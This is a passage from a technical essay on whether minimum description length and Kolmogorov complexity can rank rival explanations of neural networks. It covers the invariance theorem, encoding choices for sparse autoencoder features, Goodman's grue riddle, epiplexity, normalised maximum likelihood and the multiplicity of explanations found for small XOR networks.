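The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it and then halts. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at the idea in the 1960s. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of 10,000 ones. A program for it needs only a fixed instruction to repeat and about 14 bits to specify the number 10,000. But fewer than one in a thousand strings have a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself.

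This definition leaves the programming language open. The invariance theorem states that for any two general-purpose languages, there is a constant C such that

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C for every object x,

where K₁ and K₂ are the complexities measured in the two languages.

The proof uses a translator. Suppose someone writes an interpreter for Java programs in the language LISP, and the interpreter is c bits long. Putting it in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP program that prints x. The shortest LISP program can't be longer than this, so

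K_LISP(x) ≤ K_Java(x) + c.

The interpreter is the same for every x, so c does not depend on x. A LISP interpreter written in Java gives the inequality in the other direction, and C is the length of the longer interpreter.

Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, give a version with an explicit constant. They number all languages and define a universal machine that reads e zeros, then a one, and runs the rest of its input as a program in language number e. A program in language 200 becomes 201 bits longer. Writing the number 200 in binary, with markers to show where it ends, reduces the added length to 17 bits. The constant thus depends on details of the machine as well as on the two languages.

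### How large is the constant?

A fixed constant matters less as objects get longer. For a single short object it can be larger than everything else, which is why Grünwald and Vitányi call the theory "inherently asymptotic". They add that assigning a particular complexity to a particular string is not very meaningful. Kolmogorov thought that reasonable languages would agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff report that his example was the text of *War and Peace*, which is so long that a few hundred bits make almost no difference.

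Explanations of networks can be much shorter than a novel. The coset description of one neuron's list in the permutation network took 48 bits, 83 fewer than the representation description. The entangled and separated versions of the animal and colour model differed by 80 bits. A difference of a few hundred bits between languages could reverse either ranking.

A language that reverses a given ranking is easy to build. Suppose explanation A takes 1,000 bits and explanation B takes 1,100. In a new language, the one-bit program 0 prints B, and any program that begins with 1 runs the remaining bits in the old language. B now takes 1 bit and A takes 1,001. The new language can still express everything the old one could, using one extra bit. *LT^2C^2* points out more generally that every sequence has minimal complexity on some machine, and *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*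 (2008) describes such tailor-made languages as artificial constructions that one would prefer to avoid.

Excluding artificial languages requires a way to recognise them. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to find one that didn't rely on anybody's taste, based on the idea that an unnatural computer should be hard for other computers to emulate. Müller imagined universal computers emulating one another at random and wanted to weight each computer by how often it came up in the long run. But Müller proved that no stable set of weights exists for the set of all computers, and suggested that every other attempt to remove the constants must fail too. Using only a subclass of computers might remove part of the dependence on the choice of computer.

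The invariance theorem also does not apply to the codes that researchers use for networks. No program can find the shortest program for every object, so practical versions of MDL use narrower languages in which one can always compute the shortest description, as Grünwald explains. An SAE's lists of active features, APD's lists of attributions and a circuit's list of gates are all in such languages. The theorem relies on writing an interpreter for one language in another, and one cannot write an interpreter as a list of active features.

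The difference in length between two restricted codes can therefore keep growing with the data. If one code takes 0.01 bits per token more than another, the difference over 300 million tokens is 3 million bits. In a general-purpose language, the message could begin with a program for the better code, so the difference would never exceed the length of that program. More data makes the constant in the invariance theorem less important, but it does not bring two restricted codes into agreement.

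### Parity with and without XOR

The parity of eight bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. An XOR gate computes the parity of two bits, so seven XOR gates are enough for eight. In a language that has only AND and OR gates, with negation free, each XOR takes three gates:

a XOR b = (a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b).

Parity then takes 21 gates, and a known lower bound rules out a smaller circuit.

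Suppose researchers have tested a network on some of the 256 possible inputs, and its answers always match the input's parity. A rival explanation is a circuit of 12 AND and OR gates that gives the same answers on the tested inputs but differs from parity on some of the others. Suppose also that allowing XOR gates would not make this circuit smaller.

| Language | Parity | Rival | Shorter explanation |
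|---|---|---|---|
| AND, OR and XOR gates | 7 | 12 | Parity |
| AND and OR gates | 21 | 12 | Rival |
| AND and OR gates, with reusable definitions | 3 + 7 = 10 | 12 | Parity |

Removing XOR from the primitives reverses the ranking, but allowing definitions restores it, as the last row shows. One can define XOR once with three gates and then use the definition seven times. This comparison assumes that using a defined gate counts the same as using a primitive one, and that the rival explanation has no repeated parts to define. Like the interpreter in the invariance theorem, the definition adds its length only once. For the parity of 100 bits, the count is 99 gates with XOR as a primitive, 297 without it, and 102 with definitions. Without definitions, the count stays three times as large for any input length.

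Most circuit diagrams and lists of features have no such definitions. Gauderis and colleagues' compositional description length has them, since it counts a function only once even if several boxes use it.

A neural network has other primitives again. A ReLU neuron can add up all eight bits, and two neurons can compute an absolute value. If s is the number of ones, then

parity = 1 − | | |s − 4| − 2| − 1 |.

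For s = 3, the absolute values are 1, 1 and 0, so the parity is 1. For s = 6, they are 2, 0 and 1, so the parity is 0. Three absolute values take six neurons, fewer than the seven XOR gates, but this count omits the neurons' weights and thresholds. Comparing six neurons with seven gates therefore requires deciding how many bits each neuron and each gate takes.

In the parity example, researchers could run the network on the remaining inputs to check whether the rival explanation is wrong. Further tests cannot help choose between two explanations that agree on every input, such as the split and unsplit dictionaries.

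### Coding two features together

In the earlier toy model, concepts A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. We compared a dictionary that has one feature for each concept with a split dictionary that has separate features for A alone, B alone, and both together.

The lengths in that comparison came from a code that reports each feature separately. A joint code instead gives one codeword to each combination of active features. There are four possible outcomes: A alone, B alone, both and neither. If the concepts are independent, the outcomes have probabilities of 9%, 9%, 1% and 81%, and their entropy is 0.938 bits. If the concepts occur together on 8% of inputs, the probabilities are 2%, 2%, 8% and 88%, and the entropy is

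2 × 0.113 + 0.292 + 0.162 = 0.680 bits.

| A and B occur together | Two features, coded separately | Three features, coded separately | Either dictionary, coded jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| 8% of inputs | 0.938 | 0.685 | 0.680 |

The joint code gives both dictionaries the same length because they only label the same four outcomes differently. When both concepts are present, one dictionary has A and B active and the other has its third feature active. These two patterns have the same probability, so they have the same Shannon code length.

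The earlier preference for one dictionary over the other therefore came entirely from coding the features separately. The difference between the separate and joint code lengths measures how strongly the features depend on one another. At 8%, it is 0.258 bits for the two-feature dictionary and less than 0.01 bits for the three-feature one. When two dictionaries carry the same information, the one with the shorter separate code is the one whose features are closer to independent.

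In the animal and bird example, a dictionary with "animal" and "bird" and one with "other animal" and "bird" also take the same number of bits with a joint code, 0.992. A joint code therefore gives no reason to prefer or avoid feature absorption.

Ayonrinde and colleagues derive the separate code from independent additivity, their requirement that people can understand each feature by itself. But a sender could use a joint code to transmit which features are active, and the receiver could still interpret them one at a time after decoding. Ayonrinde and colleagues make an exception to the separate code for trees of features such as "animal" and "bird", arguing that this meets the requirement because people can understand each tree separately.

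A full joint code is impractical for a real SAE. It needs three probabilities instead of two for a pair of features, but about 2²⁵⁰⁰⁰ for 25,000 features, because it needs one for every possible combination. A usable code would have to summarise which features tend to occur together, and the summary would take extra bits. Real codes therefore lie between the separate and joint codes, and the preference for splitting depends on how much of the dependence between features they capture.

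Counting the bits needed to describe the dictionary breaks the tie, because the split dictionary has one more vector, which takes 5,376 bits for a GPT-2 layer at 7 bits per number. But the new vector is the sum of the other two, so a sender using a language with definitions could state it in a few bits, and the two dictionaries would be almost tied again.

### Four choices that can change a ranking

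The examples so far involve four kinds of choice, and the table gives one case of each. The precision case compares a narrow SAE (4,096 features, L0 of 70) with a wide one (65,536 features, L0 of 60) at equal error, using the simple bound L0 × (B + log₂ D) from the section on SAEs.

| Choice | Lengths in one language | Lengths in another |
|---|---|---|
| Primitives | With XOR: parity 7 gates, rival 12 | Without XOR: parity 21 gates, rival 12 |
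| Independence | Separate codes, concepts together on 8% of inputs: two features 0.938 bits, three features 0.685 | Joint code: both 0.680 bits |
| Precision | 7-bit strengths: narrow SAE 1,330 bits, wide SAE 1,380 | 16-bit strengths: narrow SAE 1,960 bits, wide SAE 1,920 |
| Counting the dictionary | Lists only: lookup table 35 bits per token, SAE 1,405 | With the dictionary: lookup table 5,411 bits per token, SAE 1,405 |

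The primitives include what the reader already knows. For example, the representation account of the permutation network is short only for a reader who knows group theory. An encoding can even remove a problem altogether. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that factoring whole numbers would be trivial if people wrote each number as a list of its prime factors.

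Precision changes the ranking because the bits for strengths grow with L0, while the bits for naming features also depend on the size of the dictionary. The narrow SAE has the shorter description as long as each strength takes fewer than 12 bits. Precision also determines when APD merges two parts of a network (see the earlier section on its training loss). In the procedure that Ayonrinde and colleagues propose, researchers choose a tolerance, which then determines the precision.

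The description length includes both the dictionary and the lists, unless the reader already has the dictionary.

Some rankings are less sensitive to the choice of encoding. For example, changing the number of bits per item cannot reverse the order of the separated and entangled versions of the animal and colour model, and VPD did better than ordinary transcoders on all three sparsity counts.

### Which explanations should an SAE have to beat?

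A ranking also depends on which explanations are compared. Sharkey and several readers discussed this on a forum after the publication of *Sparsify* (2024), Sharkey's research agenda for mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and colleagues summarise the agenda as three stages: break the network into functional parts, label the parts, and test whether the labels predict the network's behaviour. The forum discussion was about how to measure the length of the description from the first stage.

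One reader objected that if the goal is a short description, one could train a smaller network. Sharkey replied that the description should cover the network together with a dataset, not the network alone. A network that stores many features in few dimensions can perform different computations depending on which features an input contains. The network and dataset together are much larger than the network, so a description longer than the network can still compress them. On this view, the description would be almost the same for a smaller network that performed equally well.

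Sharkey agreed that an SAE is longer than a list of neurons as a description of the network alone. For GPT-2, for example, a dictionary of 25,000 features has 19.2 million numbers, so dictionaries for all 12 layers would have about 230 million, while the whole network has about 124 million weights. The SAE's advantage is supposed to come from having few features active on each input.

The reader then asked which other descriptions the SAE was competing with, and considered three classes:

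- **Any program that approximately outputs the network and dataset.** The reader thought it very likely that some programs would be much shorter than SAEs.
- **Fixed graphs of linear maps, measured by their number of parameters.** The reader expected Sharkey to object that these do not explain the dataset, but was then unsure in what sense SAEs do.
- **Arithmetic circuits that approximate the network on the dataset, measured by their number of edges.** This seemed the most promising class, because features might have sparse connections. But the reader doubted that SAEs would beat even the original network, let alone a pruned version of it.

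A rough calculation supports the doubt about programs. One program could store GPT-2's weights and the text, and run the network to produce the activations. At 8 bits per weight, the weights take 3.3 bits per token over 300 million tokens. The text takes at most 15.6 bits per token, so the total is about 19 bits per token, compared with 1,405 for the SAE. The program also reproduces the activations almost exactly, while the SAE loses 7% of their variance. But a person who received the program would learn nothing new about how GPT-2 works. A rule that prefers the SAE must therefore exclude this program for a reason other than length.

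Arora and colleagues later found that neuron circuits can be about as small as circuits of SAE features, which is relevant to the third class. But they counted nodes rather than edges, and only for one kind of task, so their result does not settle the reader's question.

By the end of the exchange, Sharkey and the reader agreed on the basic procedure, which was to divide the network into parts, list which parts are active on each input, and compress the list. The reader still thought that the difficulty lay in defining "parts", "active" and "compress", and that much depended on which parts were allowed. Sharkey also wanted a more formal definition, perhaps in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, but did not feel well placed to provide one. Another participant suggested using formal proofs as explanations, since they have a definite length.

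### Goodman's riddle

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem since Nelson Goodman introduced the predicate "grue" in the mid-twentieth century. An emerald is grue if it is green and examined before a certain time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses predict different colours for emeralds first examined after t.

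The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that "green" can't be called simpler than "grue" just because the definition of "grue" mentions a time, since which definition mentions a time depends on the language's basic words. Let "bleen" be the opposite of "grue", meaning blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone whose language has "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to mention a time to define "green", as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise".

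In the parity example, the 12-gate circuit corresponds to "grue". It matches parity on every tested input but differs on some others, and it is the simpler hypothesis in a language without XOR. Researchers can test the network on new inputs right away, whereas observations can't distinguish "green" from "grue" until time t.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, applies Goodman's argument to Kolmogorov complexity. Solomonoff prediction gives a higher prior probability to strings with shorter programs. After ten zeros, one would hope that it predicts another zero. The program for endless zeros is shorter than the program for ten zeros followed by ones on a "natural" machine, but longer on a "gruesome" one. Solomonoff prediction based on the gruesome machine can therefore predict a one.

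Defenders of the method reply that the predictions from different machines converge as data accumulate. Neth objects that no computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior and that computable approximations do not always converge, so one must either give up the guarantee of convergence or accept a method that nobody can use. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) adds that even ideal priors that agree up to a constant factor can make different predictions, and that many regard the choice of machine as a main challenge to the theory.

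Convergence would be of limited use for explaining networks anyway, because it concerns predictions. Two dictionaries that always give the same reconstruction make the same predictions about activations, so more inputs would not help to choose between them.

Goodman's own answer was entrenchment, the idea that people should keep using "green" because they have used it in many past predictions and "grue" in almost none. Entrenchment describes how people choose their words, but *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that it does not solve the riddle. For networks, entrenchment would favour explanations that use familiar concepts, which could be a mistake if the network computes in an unfamiliar way.

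The philosopher David Lewis proposed that some properties are objectively privileged, and called them perfectly natural. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, Lewis counted one property as more natural than another if it has a shorter and less complex definition in terms of perfectly natural ones. This gives us a privileged language if we can find out which properties are perfectly natural. Even then, according to the entry's notes, the ranking may depend on which ways of building complex predicates the language allows. The parity example shows the same effect, since allowing definitions reduced the count from 21 gates to 10.

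Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, starts from a more extreme version of the problem. One can combine all the equations of any theory into a single new symbol, Ξ, and write the theory as Ξ = 0, so every theory has one very short law. Scorzato answers that a theory must also include a set of quantities that people can measure directly, from which they can define all its other measurable quantities.

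A single direct measurement gives a central value and one connected range of error. A thermometer might read 20 ± 1 °C, but not "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". Suppose someone measures an emerald's colour close to time t, with some uncertainty about the time. The possible values form one connected region when described in terms of green and blue, but two separate regions in terms of grue and bleen, because the same colour has a different name on each side of t. Scorzato concludes that people work out "grue" from a colour and a time rather than measuring it directly. A formulation that treats grue as directly measurable is therefore not equivalent to the original theory, even if the two are logically equivalent.

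The test with split regions is hard to apply to networks, because researchers can read every weight and activation without measurement error, but the requirement to define new terms from measurable ones still applies. An SAE's encoder and decoder define each feature in terms of the activations. If a description has to include these definitions, a new feature cannot shorten an explanation merely by giving a short name to something complicated.

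## How should the encoding language be chosen?

Requiring an explanation to define its terms rules out some artificial languages, but it leaves many reasonable ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define description length relative to a background theory, which is what the reader already knows, and call the right measure of simplicity an open question. The background could come from the network's architecture, human concepts, or the limits on a reader's computing power. Another approach is to make the result depend less on which language is chosen.

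### The network's own operations

One could write explanations using only operations the network already has, such as matrix multiplication and ReLU. VPD comes close to this. Its subcomponents sum to the original weights, so any subset of them also gives weights that the same architecture could have. A transcoder instead replaces an MLP with a much wider layer, which can compute functions that the MLP cannot. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that using such a replacement requires a fairly clear idea of the computation's form in advance, because the replacement may otherwise learn a different internal structure. Restricting explanations to the network's own operations also stops people from shortening them by inventing a convenient primitive.

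One section of their paper is titled "Interpretability demands Minimum Description Length, but of what kind of description?" They ask this because they regard the length of the parameters in use as only a proxy for the length of the computation. They also have no reason to believe that limiting rank and penalising frequent use are the best ways to encourage simple computations. The frequency penalty corrects one known way rank fails to measure complexity, but rank may fail in other ways.

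They also distinguish the attribution graphs they drew with VPD from computational graphs. An attribution graph shows how strongly one part influenced another on a given input, but it isn't enough to calculate the network's output. For example, two neurons might each read a and b, which are either 0 or 1, with one computing ReLU(a + b − 1) and the other ReLU(a + b). When a and b are both 1, the gradient method assigns each input an influence of 1 on both neurons, so the two graphs look the same and take the same number of bits. But if a changes to 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. A complete description in the network's own language would have to include the −1.

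The main drawback of this language is that familiar functions can have long descriptions. Suppose part of a network squares a number between 0 and 1. ReLU neurons can only approximate the curve with straight segments, and 16 equal segments keep the error below 0.001. With three 8-bit numbers per neuron, describing the 16 neurons takes 384 bits. In a language with a list of 64 common operations that includes squaring, naming squaring takes 6 bits. The longer description is closer to the network's internal steps, but someone could read all 16 segments without noticing that they approximate squaring.

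A more basic objection is that an architecture's divisions may not match the divisions in the network's computation. Gauderis and colleagues note that computations spread over several layers can sometimes fit into fewer, and vice versa. They conclude that depth is an implementation choice and that the basic units of computation are functional, not architectural. VPD partly avoids this problem because its subcomponents can cut across neurons and attention heads, but each one still belongs to a single weight matrix.

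This language doesn't remove the researcher's own assumptions either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that every explanation of a network depends on some prior theory. Using an SAE, for example, means assuming that features are sparse and linear. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input.

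### Codes that follow human understanding

Gauderis and colleagues propose building human preferences into the code. Their compositional description length has a representation part and an interpretation part, and software can minimise only the first. They therefore want a code in which both parts always rank decompositions in the same order.

The representation length of a decomposition M is

L(M) = −log₂ P(M),

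where P is a probability distribution that the researcher chooses. Giving a decomposition a higher probability makes its description shorter. The code is comonotonic if a decomposition with a higher P never takes more bits to interpret. To achieve this, Gauderis and colleagues suggest giving higher probabilities to structures they expect people to find easier, such as sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical ones.

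With such a code, shortening the representation never lengthens the interpretation. This rules out the earlier case, in which a new decomposition saved 80 bits of representation but took 100 more bits to interpret. Because the original decomposition is easier to interpret, the code must give it the shorter representation, so software that minimises representation length keeps the original.

The guarantee holds by construction, since it restates the condition the code had to meet. To build the code, someone must already know which decomposition people find easier to understand in every pair the software might compare. The proposal therefore replaces the question of which code to use with the question of whether a code matches human understanding. Sparsity alone does not ensure a match. In the earlier example of feature absorption, the dictionary with "other animal" and "bird" is sparser than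 the one with "animal" and "bird", but it has no feature for animals in general.

Gauderis and colleagues connect their choice of code to the weak principle of explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligence whose knowledge falls within some "explanatory complexity class". The strong version extends this to all the important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who proposed both versions, leave the class undefined and state that they offer no arguments for either version. The main threat to the conjecture is what they call alien concepts, which matter to the network's computation but can't be translated into human terms.

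None of the formal results depend on the conjecture. Gauderis and colleagues say that if it is false for some network, the search for a shorter decomposition will fail and so reveal the problem. But a search can also fail because the algorithm is weak or the code matches human understanding poorly. And if the network does use alien concepts, a code that favours familiar ones may lead to a description that stays within the tolerance but doesn't capture how the network works.

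### Do shorter explanations score as more interpretable?

No published study appears to have compared the bit lengths of rival explanations of a network with how well people understand them. The closest human evidence comes from *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Participants read sets of if-then rules about aliens' food preferences or medical treatments, topics chosen so that they couldn't rely on prior knowledge. They used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a change in the facts would affect it. The experiments varied the size of the rule set, the number of newly defined concepts and how often terms were repeated. New concepts affected performance more than repetition did, across tasks and in both topics.

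A description's length in bits may not match how hard it is for a person to understand. Suppose a rule set draws on 50 terms and uses the same three-term condition four times. Writing the condition out each time takes 12 × log₂ 50 ≈ 68 bits. Defining it once and then using its name takes about 40 bits, for three terms in the definition and four uses of the name. The definition saves 28 bits, but the reader has to learn a new concept. A code meant to follow human difficulty might have to add bits for each definition, which would weaken the earlier argument that definitions make rankings less dependent on the choice of primitives.

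How researchers measure understanding also matters. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested whether five kinds of explanation helped people predict a model's outputs. Only two clearly helped, each in one setting, and people's ratings did not predict which explanations would help. A code could therefore match people's preferences but not their ability to use the explanations.

Studies of SAEs usually use a language model as the judge. The model writes a description of a feature from examples, then predicts which new texts will activate the feature. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score as the share of correct predictions. Mencattini and colleagues found that scores of this kind often moved opposite to their expectations as limits on L0 and error tightened, but they did not count bits.

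*C2R* (2026) introduced a training penalty against feature splitting and absorption, two problems on which L0 and bit counts can give conflicting results. The penalty did not significantly change the automated scores. This may be because the test, which used 15 new texts per feature, has little power to detect absorption. If a feature for words beginning with S misses 2% of those words, even 15 texts that each contain one such word would include only 0.3 misses on average. Unreliable judging is probably not the reason, since the judge agreed with people 97.3% of the time.

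Some scores also have sparsity built in. *CE-Bench* (2025) found a negative correlation between sparsity and interpretability across SAE designs, so it added a sparsity penalty to its score and tuned the penalty's size to match existing methods. Such a score is not independent evidence about whether sparsity makes features easier to understand.

### Structure that a limited reader can extract

Kolmogorov complexity puts no limit on how long a program may run. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, add such a limit. They consider programs that assign a probability to every possible dataset X within T steps of computation. Among these, they choose the program P* that minimises

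|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over datasets. This is a two-part code with a time limit. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, meaning the structure that a reader with this much computing power can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which covers everything that still looks random to that reader.

Suppose a pseudorandom number generator turns a secret key of 128 random bits into a million bits that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. Their Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 128 bits plus the length of the generator. But for a reader with limited time and no key, almost all of the million bits count as random, and the epiplexity is close to zero. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this result for secure generators.

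Finzi and colleagues also tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. The rule takes only 8 bits to state, one for each possible combination of the three old values. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which produces a regular pattern, the models quickly learned to predict the result, and both entropy and epiplexity were low. Under rule 30, the models made no progress, so entropy was at its maximum and there was almost no epiplexity. Rule 54 produced a mixture of random and learnable patterns and had high epiplexity.

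For such an automaton, the best explanation depends on how much time the reader has. Applying the rule to every cell takes 64 × 48 = 3,072 updates. A faster method might use a catalogue of patterns that move along the row and collide in predictable ways. The table gives hypothetical lengths for describing 1,000 final rows to a reader who already knows the starting rows, excluding the fixed instructions that each method needs.

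| Explanation | Steps per row | Bits to state | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the rule 48 times | 3,072 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Catalogue of moving patterns | 500 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 64,000 | 64,000 |

With a limit of 1,000 steps per row, the shortest description uses the catalogue and the epiplexity is 2,000 bits. Raising the limit to 4,000 makes the description that uses the rule the shortest, and the epiplexity drops to 8 bits. Finzi and colleagues saw a similar drop in an experiment with rule 54. As they increased the computing budget, models that directly predicted the final row extracted more structure. Beyond a certain budget, models that worked through the intermediate rows suddenly did better, and the measured epiplexity fell sharply.

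Gauderis and colleagues mention epiplexity as a direction for future work because ordinary measures of complexity assume unlimited computation and so model people poorly. It would need some adaptation to compare explanations, because Finzi and colleagues designed it for choosing training data, where more structure is often desirable. A researcher comparing explanations would instead choose the one with the shortest total length among those the reader has time to use.

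The definition still requires a choice of programming language, since |P| is the length of a program on a fixed machine, and it adds a second choice, the time limit. The estimates are also rough. The simpler of two estimation methods trains a neural network on the data and measures the area under its loss curve above the final loss. Its estimates are typically several times larger than those of the more rigorous method, although the two usually rank datasets similarly.

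The most serious objection is that the reader in these experiments is a neural network. The structure it extracts is in its weights, so a person would then need an explanation of those weights. A limit on arithmetic operations is also a poor proxy for the limits of human memory and attention, so a description within the limit may still be too hard for anyone to follow.

### Normalised maximum likelihood

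Statisticians have a way to avoid choosing a separate code for each hypothesis in a family. For any data z, one can ask how many bits the best hypothesis in the family would have needed if someone had picked it after seeing z. No real code can match this for every possible z, and the extra bits are called the regret. Normalised maximum likelihood (NML) is the code with the smallest worst-case regret. It assigns the probability

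p(z) = max p_θ(z) / Σ max p_θ(z′),

where θ ranges over the hypotheses and the sum covers all data z′ that could have occurred. The regret is the logarithm of that sum, and it is the same for all data.

The earlier string of ten binary digits with two ones shows how this can change a ranking. The two-part code took 10.7 bits, so the biased coin lost to the fair coin's 10 bits. With NML, the best coin in hindsight needs 7.22 bits. The sum for ten digits is 4.66, so the regret adds log₂ 4.66 = 2.22 bits, and the biased coin wins with a total of 9.44. The two-part code wasted bits by giving the same string several possible descriptions, one for each coin that could have produced it.

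The sum is infinite for many families, including normal distributions with an unknown mean. Grünwald and Roos explain that weighting the hypotheses with a luckiness function can fix this. The weights determine which data get short descriptions early on and which need a larger sample. For example, someone might favour models with few variables in the hope that they will predict well enough, without believing that the truth is so simple. Gauderis and colleagues suggest the same attitude for readers who doubt explanatory optimism. If the hope is wrong, the code is less efficient, but its worst-case guarantee still holds.

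The user must choose the luckiness function, and Grünwald and Roos acknowledge that this choice is often partly subjective. *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* (2020) also notes that the resulting complexity measure varies with the choice. Sometimes there is a natural default, such as equal weights when the sum is finite, or weights based on the first few observations.

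NML also leaves open the choice of family, which is where most disagreements about networks arise. It can set a fair code for circuits of AND and OR gates, but it does not determine whether XOR should be a primitive. The sum also requires a list of every possible outcome. For a single trained network, this means deciding which other networks training could have produced, which is much like Hilton's problem of deciding what counts as a random circuit. Because NML encodes the data with the whole family at once, its length does not generally split into an explanation and a remainder, so there may be no separate explanation to read.

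### Reporting a ranking under several codes

Researchers could instead calculate description lengths under several codes and claim a ranking only when the codes agree. The table gives these lengths for the two SAEs from the previous section, which have equal error. The narrow one has 4,096 features with an L0 of 70, and the wide one has 65,536 features with an L0 of 60. The last row adds the length of the dictionary, which has 768 numbers per feature at 7 bits each, spread over a million tokens.

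| Code | Narrow SAE (bits per token) | Wide SAE (bits per token) | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered list, 7-bit strengths | 1,330 | 1,380 | Narrow by 50 |
| Ordered list, 16-bit strengths | 1,960 | 1,920 | Wide by 40 |
| Unordered list, 7-bit strengths | 997 | 1,108 | Narrow by 111 |
| Unordered list, 16-bit strengths | 1,627 | 1,648 | Narrow by 21 |
| Unordered list, 7-bit strengths, with dictionary | 1,019 | 1,460 | Narrow by 441 |

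The narrow SAE has the shorter description under four of the five codes, but the codes are so similar that a simple count would be misleading. The exception, the ordered list with 16-bit strengths, spends bits on an unnecessary order. Removing the order shortens both descriptions and makes the narrow SAE's the shorter one, which is a good reason to discard that row. With unordered lists, the wide SAE's description becomes shorter only when each strength takes more than about 18 bits. A report could therefore favor the narrow SAE up to that precision, provided that the code names features independently.

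That last condition matters because wide dictionaries often contain groups of related features, and a code that exploits these relationships could help the wide SAE more. At 7 bits, the code would have to save 111 bits per token more for the wide SAE than for the narrow one, or almost 2 bits for each of the wide SAE's 60 active features. Reporting the margin lets readers judge how likely such a saving is, even if nobody has built the code.

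The weakness of this approach is that someone has to choose which codes to include. Anyone can build a language that reverses a given ranking, so requiring agreement among all possible codes would rule out every ranking. Researchers could fix the list before calculating any lengths, require each code to include the definitions of its terms, and use only as much precision as is needed to meet the tolerance. These rules are conventions too, but other people can see them and repeat the calculation with different ones.

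Some explanations would remain unranked. In the toy model with concepts A and B, separate codes favour one dictionary or the other, while a joint code gives them equal lengths, so researchers would have to report a tie unless they had a reason to prefer separate codes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would like the field to settle on a single concept of simplicity so that researchers can compare all explanations on the same scale. A shared code would give every pair a definite result, but some of those results would reverse under another equally reasonable code.

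## Is the shortest faithful explanation the one the network implements?

A short explanation can be useful even if the network computes its answers another way, because people can remember it, check it and make predictions with it. Shortness is evidence about the mechanism only if networks tend to use mechanisms that have short descriptions in the researcher's encoding language.

Networks that do modular addition show the difference. The best-known one adds modulo 113, so listing its answers for all 113² = 12,769 possible inputs takes about 87,000 bits. In a language with 64 named operations, "add modulo 113" takes about 13 bits, 6 for the operation and 7 for the number. But networks of this kind turn numbers into angles on circles, as in the earlier example with modulo 59, and a description of that mechanism must at least specify which frequencies the network uses. The network that Yip and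 colleagues studied uses four of 29 possible frequencies, and specifying which four already takes 14.5 bits. If the tolerance covers only outputs, MDL therefore selects the 13-bit description. Testing more inputs cannot change this, because that description is correct for all of them.

### Many explanations of one small network

Testing a network's internals can rule out more explanations than testing its outputs. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether such tests leave only one explanation, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons.

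They first looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them. Of all the possible circuits, 85 gave the right answer on every test input when run alone. For each of these 85, they looked for ways to label every neuron with a logic gate that matched its activations. They found an average of 536 consistent sets of labels per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for its variables in the network. They tested each match with interchange interventions, which take the activations that supposedly represent a variable on one input and insert them while the network processes another. If the match is right, the output should change as the algorithm predicts. Two different algorithms passed every such test, with 159 ways of assigning their variables to neurons. Together, the two searches found 45,702 explanations,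 most of them incompatible with one another. Choosing one takes 15.5 bits of information that the tests do not provide.

Counting bits would eliminate many of these explanations, but it can leave ties. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 sets of labels for one circuit in another XOR network, with five neurons labeled in each set. At 4 bits per label, as in the earlier six-node example, every set takes 20 bits, ignoring the thresholds that separate 0 from 1. In 12 of the sets, the output doesn't depend on one of the neurons, so leaving out its label saves 4 bits. These 12 sets then reduce to four different explanations of equal length.

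Two of the four label the first neuron NAND, which is 0 only when both inputs are 1. The other two label it NOR, which is 1 only when both inputs are 0. Both labels fit because the neuron has three levels of activation: low when both inputs are 1, medium when one is, and high when neither is. A threshold below the medium level gives NAND, and a threshold above it gives NOR. The choice between them arises because the labels must be binary. With three-valued labels, a single description could cover both by stating that the activation falls as the number of ones rises.

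As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. The larger figures are underestimates, because Méloux and colleagues checked only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, so experiments on networks with a single simple task may exaggerate the problem.

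Méloux and colleagues doubt that Occam's razor can settle the choice between explanations. In their experiments, simplicity did not single out one explanation, and they question whether an explanation should be rejected because it has one more node than a completely different one.

### Does the problem persist in larger networks?

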